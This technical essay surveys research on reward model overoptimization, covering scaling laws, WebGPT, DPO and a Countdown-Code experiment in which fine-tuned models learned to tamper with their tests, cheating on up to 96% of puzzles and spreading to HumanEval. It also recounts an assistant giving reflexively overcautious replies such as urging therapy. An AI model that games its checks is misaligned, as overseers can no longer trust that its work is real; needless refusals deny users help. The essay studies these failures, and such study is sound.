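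The experiments testing this idea used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and reward models that differed in accuracy and in how widely they spread their scores. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The variance of a reward model's scores under the starting policy had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward after one epoch and 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Higher accuracy on the policy's own answers did not predict larger gains, with correlations of −0.76 and −0.28. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave nearly equal scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. These figures come from only a handful of reward models.

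The variance also depends on the policy. In an experiment with several language models and four public reward models, Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between starting policies. They did not test using the same scorer first for filtering and then for reinforcement learning, so applying their theorem to two-stage pipelines is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because selection by a scorer acts on the same score differences that reinforcement learning with that scorer depends on.

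Slower learning offers some protection when the scorer is flawed, because a run of fixed length then optimizes less strongly for high scores. But a developer who sees a flat reward curve may train longer or raise the learning rate. Standard GRPO has a similar effect automatically, because it divides each score's distance from its group's average by the group's standard deviation. Small remaining differences therefore count as much as large ones did, including those that are mostly error.

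### Less accuracy at high scores

The score differences that remain after filtering are also less reliable. Part of this is statistical and would happen even if the scorer stayed the same. If true reward and error are normally distributed and contribute equally to the score, the correlation between score and true reward is 0.71. It falls to 0.51 among the winners of best-of-10 and 0.39 among the winners of best-of-100, because selection removes most of the variation in the score but little of the disagreement between the score and the true reward. The same thing happens when a university admits students by test score and the scores barely predict grades among those admitted.

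These figures assume exact imitation. Ordinary fine-tuning narrows the answers less, so it should weaken the correlation less too.

A reward model can also become less reliable at high scores. When a calibrated reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of beating another, that answer wins about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less well calibrated at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons between very good answers. They concluded that a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better answer.

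Bai and colleagues measured how a policy comes to exploit its reward model's errors during training. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed at first but later separated, with the reward model not used to train the policy giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues caution that the two reward models may share weaknesses, in which case the gap between their scores understates the problem.

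An earlier version of their assistant often gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed the slightest displeasure. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within their range. In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, annotators had been choosing the more harmful answer, so the reward model's training data contained many examples of what to avoid and almost no excellent replies to difficult requests.

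A policy fine-tuned on top-scoring answers begins reinforcement learning further up this range, so it reaches the poorly calibrated region after fewer steps. If the same reward model did the filtering, it has also not been trained on any new comparisons from that region.

### The case for a filtered start

Filtering first plausibly makes reinforcement learning safer, because a policy that already writes good answers needs a shorter run. In the example, after a first stage of strength 1, reinforcement learning needs to add only 1 more to reach the ideal total of 2. That run moves the policy 1 nat from where the run began, compared with 4 nats for a run that supplies the full strength of 2. Best-of-n can make no answer more than $n$ times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning can keep amplifying a rare exploit, so it may be wise to give best-of-n a larger share of the optimization.

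The benefit requires the developer to shorten the run. If reinforcement learning still adds its usual 2, the total is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75.

Starting reinforcement learning too early also has risks. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that training hardly converged without prior fine-tuning, because the base model followed the task so poorly that almost all its answers scored very low. The policy also hacked the reward when training began from scratch or from an early fine-tuned checkpoint, with the reward rising while the success rate stayed flat or low. Low variance in scores can therefore be a problem both when nearly all answers fail and when nearly all already score highly.

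*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* also supports starting from filtered data. It reports that a round of rejection sampling before further reinforcement learning improved results on mathematical benchmarks, where a higher score means more correct answers and not just higher reward model scores. General reasoning benchmarks improved by similar amounts.

Other experiments show that a stronger starting model can end up worse than a weaker one after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models from stronger fine-tuned checkpoints could finish well behind those from weaker ones, even when the reinforcement learning was identical. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate screens, the model fine-tuned for one epoch started with a lower reward than models fine-tuned for up to five epochs, but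 it learned faster and finished with the highest reward. *PriFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that produced a strong checkpoint with less left to gain from reinforcement learning, especially when the model had 16 attempts at each problem.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same reversal on Qwen2.5-7B. Before reinforcement learning, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than their gentler method when the model got one attempt per problem. Afterward, it scored an average of 4.49 percentage points lower across six math and code benchmarks.

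These studies varied how developers fine-tuned on demonstrations but not whether the later reward had selected those demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about filtering. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* identifies the cause as a mismatch between the source of the demonstrations and the policy that later learns from its own answers. Rejection sampling from the current policy largely avoids that mismatch, but selecting among another model's answers, as NVIDIA did for Llama-Nemotron, does not. The loss of variety is harder to avoid, because any selection strong enough to shorten the reinforcement learning run also removes some of the differences between answers that the policy would learn from.

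## Measurements of overoptimization in best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A second stage with the same scorer can help or harm, depending on how far the policy can move before the true reward starts to fall. The last section's illustration used invented numbers for that distance. Researchers have to measure it for real reward models, and Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements at OpenAI in 2022.

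### A reward model in place of human judges

Collecting enough human judgments to find where the true reward peaks would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

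The policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, had learned only from human demonstrations, so no scorer had curated its data. The experiment therefore measures a single stage of optimization. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO without a KL penalty, except when studying the penalty. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

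One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results on a single question vary erratically, and a smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also rated the pothole answer above the sponge, so its scores don't quite match human judgment.

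### The two fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-n and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The two methods have separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient.

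The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit. That is weak evidence on its own, but they also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope predicted the later part of training less well or needed another parameter.

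Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where it equals $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so the following example uses invented values of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.42$ and $\beta=0.15$ for reinforcement learning.

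| Method | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.6 | 6.05 | 0.91 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 10.0 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 | 14.1 | 0.32 |

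The best-of-n curve peaks at about 147 answers. The curve is very flat near the peak, so a developer who samples several times more answers than that loses little gold score. The peak's position depends heavily on $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 moves the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million answers, and doubles the gold score at the peak to 1.6.

Reinforcement learning reaches its peak gold score at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does. In *Lecture 9* of an online course on post-training, Lambert estimates the difference in Gao and colleagues' plots at roughly a factor of ten. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n did, but it later reached a higher gold score.

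The last section's illustration follows the best-of-n formula exactly. A stage of strength $\lambda$ moved the policy $\lambda^2$ nats, so $d=\lambda$, and the gain of $\lambda-\lambda^2/4$ is the curve with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. Two stages with the same scorer reached $d=4$, where this curve returns to zero. A feature whose harm grows with the square of its shift would therefore produce the measured shape, though the fit does not show that this is the actual mechanism. Not every imperfect scorer produces a peak, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) emphasizes.

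### What the coefficients mean

Gao and colleagues link each coefficient to a different kind of error. In their runs, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to $d$. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the slope of the linear part of the gold score. They attribute the gap between $\alpha$ and the proxy's steeper slope to the winner's curse, which inflates the proxy score without making the answers worse.

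"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of $\beta$ to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparison data. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps, so the gold score falls. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiments did not vary the two kinds of error separately to confirm it.

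Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak gold score for other proxies. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, so a larger proxy made little difference early in a run but let the policy move further before the gold score fell.

Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons instead of one reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

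In this experiment, policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

The KL penalty worked like early stopping in these runs and did not help either. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. A developer who can see only the proxy score could therefore mistake a penalized run for an improvement.

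### A second run with the same reward model

The reinforcement learning curve can be extended to a pipeline with two runs. Gao and colleagues consider $k$ runs that each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a newly trained reward model for each. If the distances add and the coefficients stay the same, the total gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

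The gold score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with one reward model throughout. The $\alpha$ term does not change, so using new reward models does not reduce the winner's curse.

In the example, a first run that stops at its peak has a gold score of 0.91. A second run over the same distance lowers the score to 0.56 if it uses the same reward model and raises it to 1.81 if it uses a new one. Both second-run figures are extrapolations based on assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test. The second assumption is generous, because a reward model trained on similar comparisons may well have the same errors as the first.

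The formula also describes two runs of reinforcement learning, whereas the pipelines considered here begin with selection and fine-tuning. Still, it estimates the harm from reusing a scorer based on two measurable quantities, how far the policy has moved in total and how quickly the scorer degrades.

### WebGPT, where one reward model did both jobs

OpenAI had already tried the two methods together on one reward model in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing what it found. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 human demonstrations to get a baseline, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons. They used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers to give the user, and to provide the reward for PPO with a KL penalty toward the baseline.

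At 175 billion parameters, best-of-64 beat the baseline in 68% of comparisons, and the model trained by reinforcement learning beat it in 58%. Combining the two gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its main systems.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 68% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.75 and a 58% win rate to a gap of 0.32. If the two gains had added in full, the combination would have beaten the baseline about 75% of the time and best-of-64 alone 58% of the time, but almost none of the second gain appeared.

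Nakano and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that both methods optimized the same reward model, which was easy to overoptimize, especially by reinforcement learning. The other is that reinforcement learning made the policy's answers less varied, so 64 samples covered fewer possibilities. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Using an independent reward model to choose among the trained policy's answers could have done so, because it might correct the first reward model's errors but could not restore answers the policy had stopped writing.

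They also suggest why selection did better than reinforcement learning on its own. With 64 attempts, the model could visit many more websites, and the reward model could score the results after the browsing was done. Selection also needed no tuning. Finally, most of the comparisons came from the baseline and from best-of-n sampling, so the reward model was trained on more answers like those from selection than like those from reinforcement learning. In a pipeline that uses one scorer for selection and then for reinforcement learning, the same bias in the comparisons would make the scorer less reliable during reinforcement learning.

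WebGPT is only partial evidence about data curation because it used best-of-n to answer users and never fine-tuned on the winners. Selecting answers this way exposes users to the full winner's curse, including errors specific to one answer, most of which would have been lost in fine-tuning on thousands of winners. WebGPT also used the reward model in the opposite order, for reinforcement learning first and then for selection. The experiment still shows that two worthwhile gains from one reward model can fail to be additive, even without a visible loss of quality.

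A small experiment from October 2026 separates the kinds of error more clearly. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) added controlled errors to an exact check of answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Hou used each flawed check both as the reward for training a 1-billion-parameter model and to choose among 32 answers from the untrained model.

| Check | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (two runs) | Accuracy of best-of-32 |
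|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18% | 21% |
| Exact | 44% (one run) | 77% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 42% and 46% | 53% |
| Format of the answer only | 26% and 23% | 21% |

Randomly flipping verdicts barely affected reinforcement learning, but it removed 43% of the possible gain from selection. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so unrelated mistakes largely cancel, while selection returns a single answer. The loss is largest on hard questions. If the model solves a question 2% of the time and 10% of verdicts are flipped, only about 16% of the answers that pass are correct.

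The format check is a purely systematic error, and averaging did not help with it. The trained model followed the format 97% of the time but gained only a few points of accuracy. Hou measured the two uses separately and did not test them in sequence. When errors are random, using a scorer to select training data probably gives results more like those for reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning also averages the errors out.

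### Similar curves without a separate reward model

By 2024, many developers had replaced reinforcement learning with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The method starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and solves for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, $r$ equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

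$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient. The policy acts as its own reward model, so it was unclear whether overoptimization would still occur.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports overoptimization in DPO and two related methods. The researchers used these methods, with seven penalty strengths, to train models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

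Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support the finding that win rates rise and then fall, but do not show which of these two formulas describes the pattern better.

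Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss not determining how much probability the policy gives to answers outside the data. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy can meet this condition by splitting its probability between A and B, or by giving nearly all of it to an answer C that nobody compared. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

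Training with these methods also usually reuses data. Before running DPO, developers typically fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answer from each comparison, then use the same comparisons for preference training. An annotator's bias therefore affects both stages, even though neither uses a scorer.

Newer experiments have found the same rise and fall with other kinds of scorer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

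Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used judge models to supply preferences for creative writing. In their online version of DPO, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt and was trained on the judge's choice between them. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold model. Smaller judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the less accurate judge reached a higher peak score from the gold model.

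When a policy was optimized with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, its gold rating peaked at 803 on a chess-style Elo scale and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy optimized with an untrained version of the same judge was rated 542. A developer who chose between the two judges by their accuracy on a fixed test set, and then ran 460 steps, would have ended up with the worse policy.

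The design may favour the judges that answered without reasoning first. The gold model also answered this way and came from the same kind of supervised training, so those judges may have shared its errors. Raychev and colleagues say that their ranking depends on the gold model they chose, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

### How many comparisons, how much optimization

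Gao and colleagues found clean trends for the size of the reward model but not for the amount of data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a law for the data. If the scorer was trained on $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

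When $K$ is small, the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons contain no more information that the policy can use, and further optimization either has no effect or does harm.

The theorem behind this law describes a simplified world. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. For every policy that learns about rewards only through the comparisons, the gain is at most

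$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first of the proof's two limits comes from the KL budget. A policy chosen independently of the rewards gains nothing on average, and a policy within $K$ nats of it can gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. Minimizing over $t$ gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. Of the $2M$, only about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even if all their rewards were known exactly, a policy could do no better than pick the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

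For large budgets, a simple procedure achieves a gain within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compares every pair, and picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. The same law holds if the labels are noisy, although it may take more data to appear.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores, and the proxy reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained each size of proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a 4-billion-parameter chat model. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any $n$.

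For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The data clearly rule out linear growth in $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, because multiplying $M$ by 500 only doubles $\log M$. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. With noisy labels, the fits explained less of the variation, about 95% to 96%, and $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy.

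The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning. Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 sampled answers by $e^{\lambda r}$, which gives the ideal result of KL-penalized training, and found the same law. Gao and colleagues found that actual PPO runs use much more KL divergence for the same gain, so a developer cannot use $\log M$ directly as a KL limit for PPO. The gold scores also departed somewhat from the normal distribution that the theorem assumes.

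### One budget for both stages

Aouad and colleagues study one stage of optimization, but their upper bound applies to any policy whose information about the rewards comes from the $M$ comparisons, however the policy was produced. This includes a policy that has gone through selection and fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, with one scorer. One can infer that these two stages share one budget set by the data, so whatever the first uses is no longer available to the second. Nobody has tested this inference on a real pipeline.

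With $M=300{,}000$ and $p=0.001$, the data support moving about 6.4 nats from the original policy. This $p$ is a guess, since its value for real prompts is unknown. A model that perfectly imitates best-of-100 has already moved 3.6 nats. When both stages push in the same direction, the square roots of their distances add, so the second stage can move only $(\sqrt{6.4}-\sqrt{3.6})^2\approx0.4$ nats from the fine-tuned model. A developer who ignored the first stage and allowed the second 6.4 nats would end up nearly 20 nats from the original policy, about three times what the comparisons support.

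New labels raise the maximum gain slowly. Training a separate scorer for the second stage on another 300,000 comparisons brings the budget to 7.1 nats and increases the maximum gain by only 5%. Splitting the existing comparisons between two scorers does not change the maximum gain.

Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated runs gives a much larger benefit from a new reward model than Aouad and colleagues' theorem does. The theorem limits how much a policy can gain, while the formula estimates how much harm a flawed scorer does when optimization continues past the peak. A second scorer could prevent much of that harm without raising the limit on the policy's gain. Aouad and colleagues' model also gives every response its own independent reward, so systematic errors can't build up around a feature that many responses share, such as length.

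The theorem also assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing anything about their rewards. Comparisons between answers from an already improved policy break that assumption and could be considerably more useful than the same number collected at the start.

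## An experiment with flawed tests used as filter and as reward

WebGPT used one reward model both to select answers and to optimize the policy, but it never fine-tuned on the selected answers. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran both stages in the usual order, filtering fine-tuning data with a flawed test and then using the same test as the reward in reinforcement learning. They kept an exact check out of training so they could count how often the policy cheated.

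### A puzzle with a test that the model can change

Each task is a puzzle from the number game Countdown. The model has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few given whole numbers, using each exactly once. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with $3\times5+7$. The puzzle comes as two short program files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other tests the answer. The model returns both files.

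The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original puzzle. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by tampering with the test or the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as a cheat if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

They chose this design because other researchers had seen models tamper with tests in the same way in real training environments. Still, their prompt makes cheating unusually tempting. It tells the model that it will earn a reward only if the test passes, and doesn't forbid changing the test.

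To make the fine-tuning data, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 answers. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The team kept all 15,599 answers that passed the test, and about 1.2% of them (roughly 190) were cheats.

This filter discarded so few answers that it barely changed the share of cheats. It would have raised the share considerably if a weaker model had written the answers. For example, if a model solves 20% of the puzzles and cheats on 2%, 9% of the answers that pass are cheats.

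### Which models cheated

The team trained eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. The reinforcement learning used GRPO on new puzzles, and the reward combined the flawed test with a check of the answer's format.

Without fine-tuning beforehand, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six models got better at the puzzles, even though their reward was just as flawed.

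The results changed when the team fine-tuned models on the filtered answers before reinforcement learning. Cheating was still near zero when reinforcement learning began, but in several models it rose sharply within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat before, peaked at cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token, and on 85% with ordinary random sampling.

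Some models were less affected, with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B staying below 20% and Llama 3.1 8B staying near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training might explain this, but did not test it.

As cheating spread, the true reward fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B and stopped rising in the two models that had learned to cheat by themselves. Once Qwen2.5-7B was cheating on 96% of puzzles, it was solving at most 4% honestly, though it could have learned to solve them well.

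The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always tampered with the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught the model a particular way to cheat as well as a tendency to cheat. That is plausible, but the difference in model size could also explain the result.

### Varying the share of cheats

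To see whether the smaller models had resisted because they saw too few cheats, the team built fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 answers, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. They replaced honest answers with cheats, so the amount of training stayed the same.

| Model | Cheating with 5% cheats in the data | Cheating with 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45% to 52% |
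| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45% to 52% |

In all three models, cheating rose latest when 5% of the data were cheats. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of cheats affected only how soon cheating took over.

The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. A set of 2,000 answers with 5% cheats contains 100 of them, about half as many as the full dataset, yet Llama 3.2 3B cheated far more after training on the smaller set. But the smaller set has far fewer honest solutions, so the model may have cheated more partly because it had learned less about solving puzzles.

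Fine-tuning on slightly contaminated data can even reduce cheating in a model that would have discovered it anyway. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, but on only 19% when it was first fine-tuned on data containing 5% cheats. The honest examples, which made up the other 95%, may have reduced cheating more than the cheats increased it.

### Cheating on other tasks

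Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks. The models could see up to three tests per problem, with the rest hidden. A monitor model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had been written to fit those tests rather than to solve the problem.

Among the programs that passed, the share of cheats rose from 0.03 in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 0.38 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 0.04 to 0.41. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 0.03 after fine-tuning and reached 0.17 after reinforcement learning. On a harder set of problems from the website LeetCode, the final shares were between 0.10 and 0.14.

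These figures are less exact than those for the puzzles, because they depend on the monitor's judgment. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial. Even so, the models had apparently learned something broader than a single trick, since cheating on HumanEval took a different form from cheating on the puzzles.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases this kind of behaviour in frontier models. They could not tell how much of it came from exploits that training had rewarded, because they did not have access to details of how companies had trained those models. The HumanEval results show that such exploits can spread to other tasks, at least in small models.

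### Removing the cheats from the data

In the most informative test, the team used the exact check to remove every cheat from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward. Cheating stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition compared for this model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Cheating at the end |
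|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | did not emerge |
| Fine-tuning on the filtered answers only | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the filtered answers, then reinforcement learning | 96% |
| Fine-tuning with the cheats removed, then reinforcement learning | near zero |

The last two rows differ only in whether the data included about 190 cheats. This rules out some other effect of fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers, such as their style, as the reason the model became prone to cheating. The table also shows that neither stage was enough by itself. Filtering with the flawed test did little visible harm until reinforcement learning rewarded the same mistakes.

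This is the clearest evidence of compounding I know of, but it comes from a special case. The filter selected among answers written by another model, not the policy's own. The scorer was a test with an obvious loophole and only two possible scores, whereas a learned reward model usually has many small biases.

The team also did not try filtering the data with one flawed test and then training on a reward with a different loophole. If cheating stayed low in such a run, the harm would depend on both stages sharing the same error. If cheating rose, the demonstrations would have taught the model to look for loopholes in general, and changing the scorer would offer less protection. The HumanEval results make the second outcome a real possibility.

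### Why 190 cheats had such a large effect

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces. A run that makes five passes over 4,000 puzzles, with eight answers per puzzle on each pass, produces 160,000 answers. If the policy cheats once in ten million answers, it will probably never cheat during training, and the loophole will do no harm. If fine-tuning raises the rate to 1%, each batch of 256 answers will contain two or three cheats on average. The demonstrations could therefore have had their effect simply by making cheating common enough to be reinforced.

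That explains how cheating starts, but not why it takes over. In the theory of added strengths, training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. A cheat and an honest solution both score 1, so the ratio between them on a given puzzle should stay the same. If the policy solves a puzzle 20% of the time and cheats 1%, ideal training would end with about 95% honest solutions and 5% cheats. Cheating should dominate only on puzzles that the policy almost never solves. Qwen2.5-7B could learn to solve 78% of the puzzles, so a cheating rate of 96% is much higher than the theory suggests.

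Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. When one cheat works everywhere, each reward it earns on one prompt makes it more likely on all the rest. A wrong answer that passes on only one prompt becomes less likely, because it fails on the others and those failures lower its probability.

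They tested this on a tiny network that learned 64 multiplication problems. The check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The network's supervised training included some of these wrong answers, so the check's errors affected both stages, as in Countdown-Code. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Although the check had the same number of errors in both cases, GRPO lowered this share by 10 percentage points when each problem had a different wrong answer and raised it by 66 points when all 64 shared the same one.

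In a related test, each problem got its own copy of the network, and error growth no longer depended on how widely the errors were shared, which supports the explanation based on shared weights. But the results varied with the training settings. With another optimizer at a low learning rate, the widely shared error grew little on average, and at high learning rates even the errors confined to one problem grew.

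A cheat that passes the tests on every puzzle is an extreme systematic error. In this experiment, reinforcement learning favoured such errors over idiosyncratic ones, as fine-tuning does.

### Other remedies in the same setting

Khalifa and colleagues tried three ways to suppress cheating during reinforcement learning, after Qwen2.5-7B had learned from the contaminated data. All three reduced cheating to below 20%, but some had serious drawbacks.

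- **Warnings in the prompt.** Telling the model not to touch the test worked fastest. But the stricter of two warnings drove the true reward to zero, and the milder one left it near 0.40.
- **Inoculation prompting.** The developer tells the model about the loophole during training and drops the instruction afterward. The model cheated on nearly every training puzzle but hardly ever when tested without the instruction. Its true reward was low early on and recovered only partly.
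- **Penalties.** The team subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for each cheat. Larger penalties worked better, and the true reward kept improving.

Even with the largest penalty, a cheat earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. The penalty still helped because an honest solution now earned more than a cheat, which was not true under the original reward. It also helped on other tasks, with the cheating rate on HumanEval falling from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty increased.

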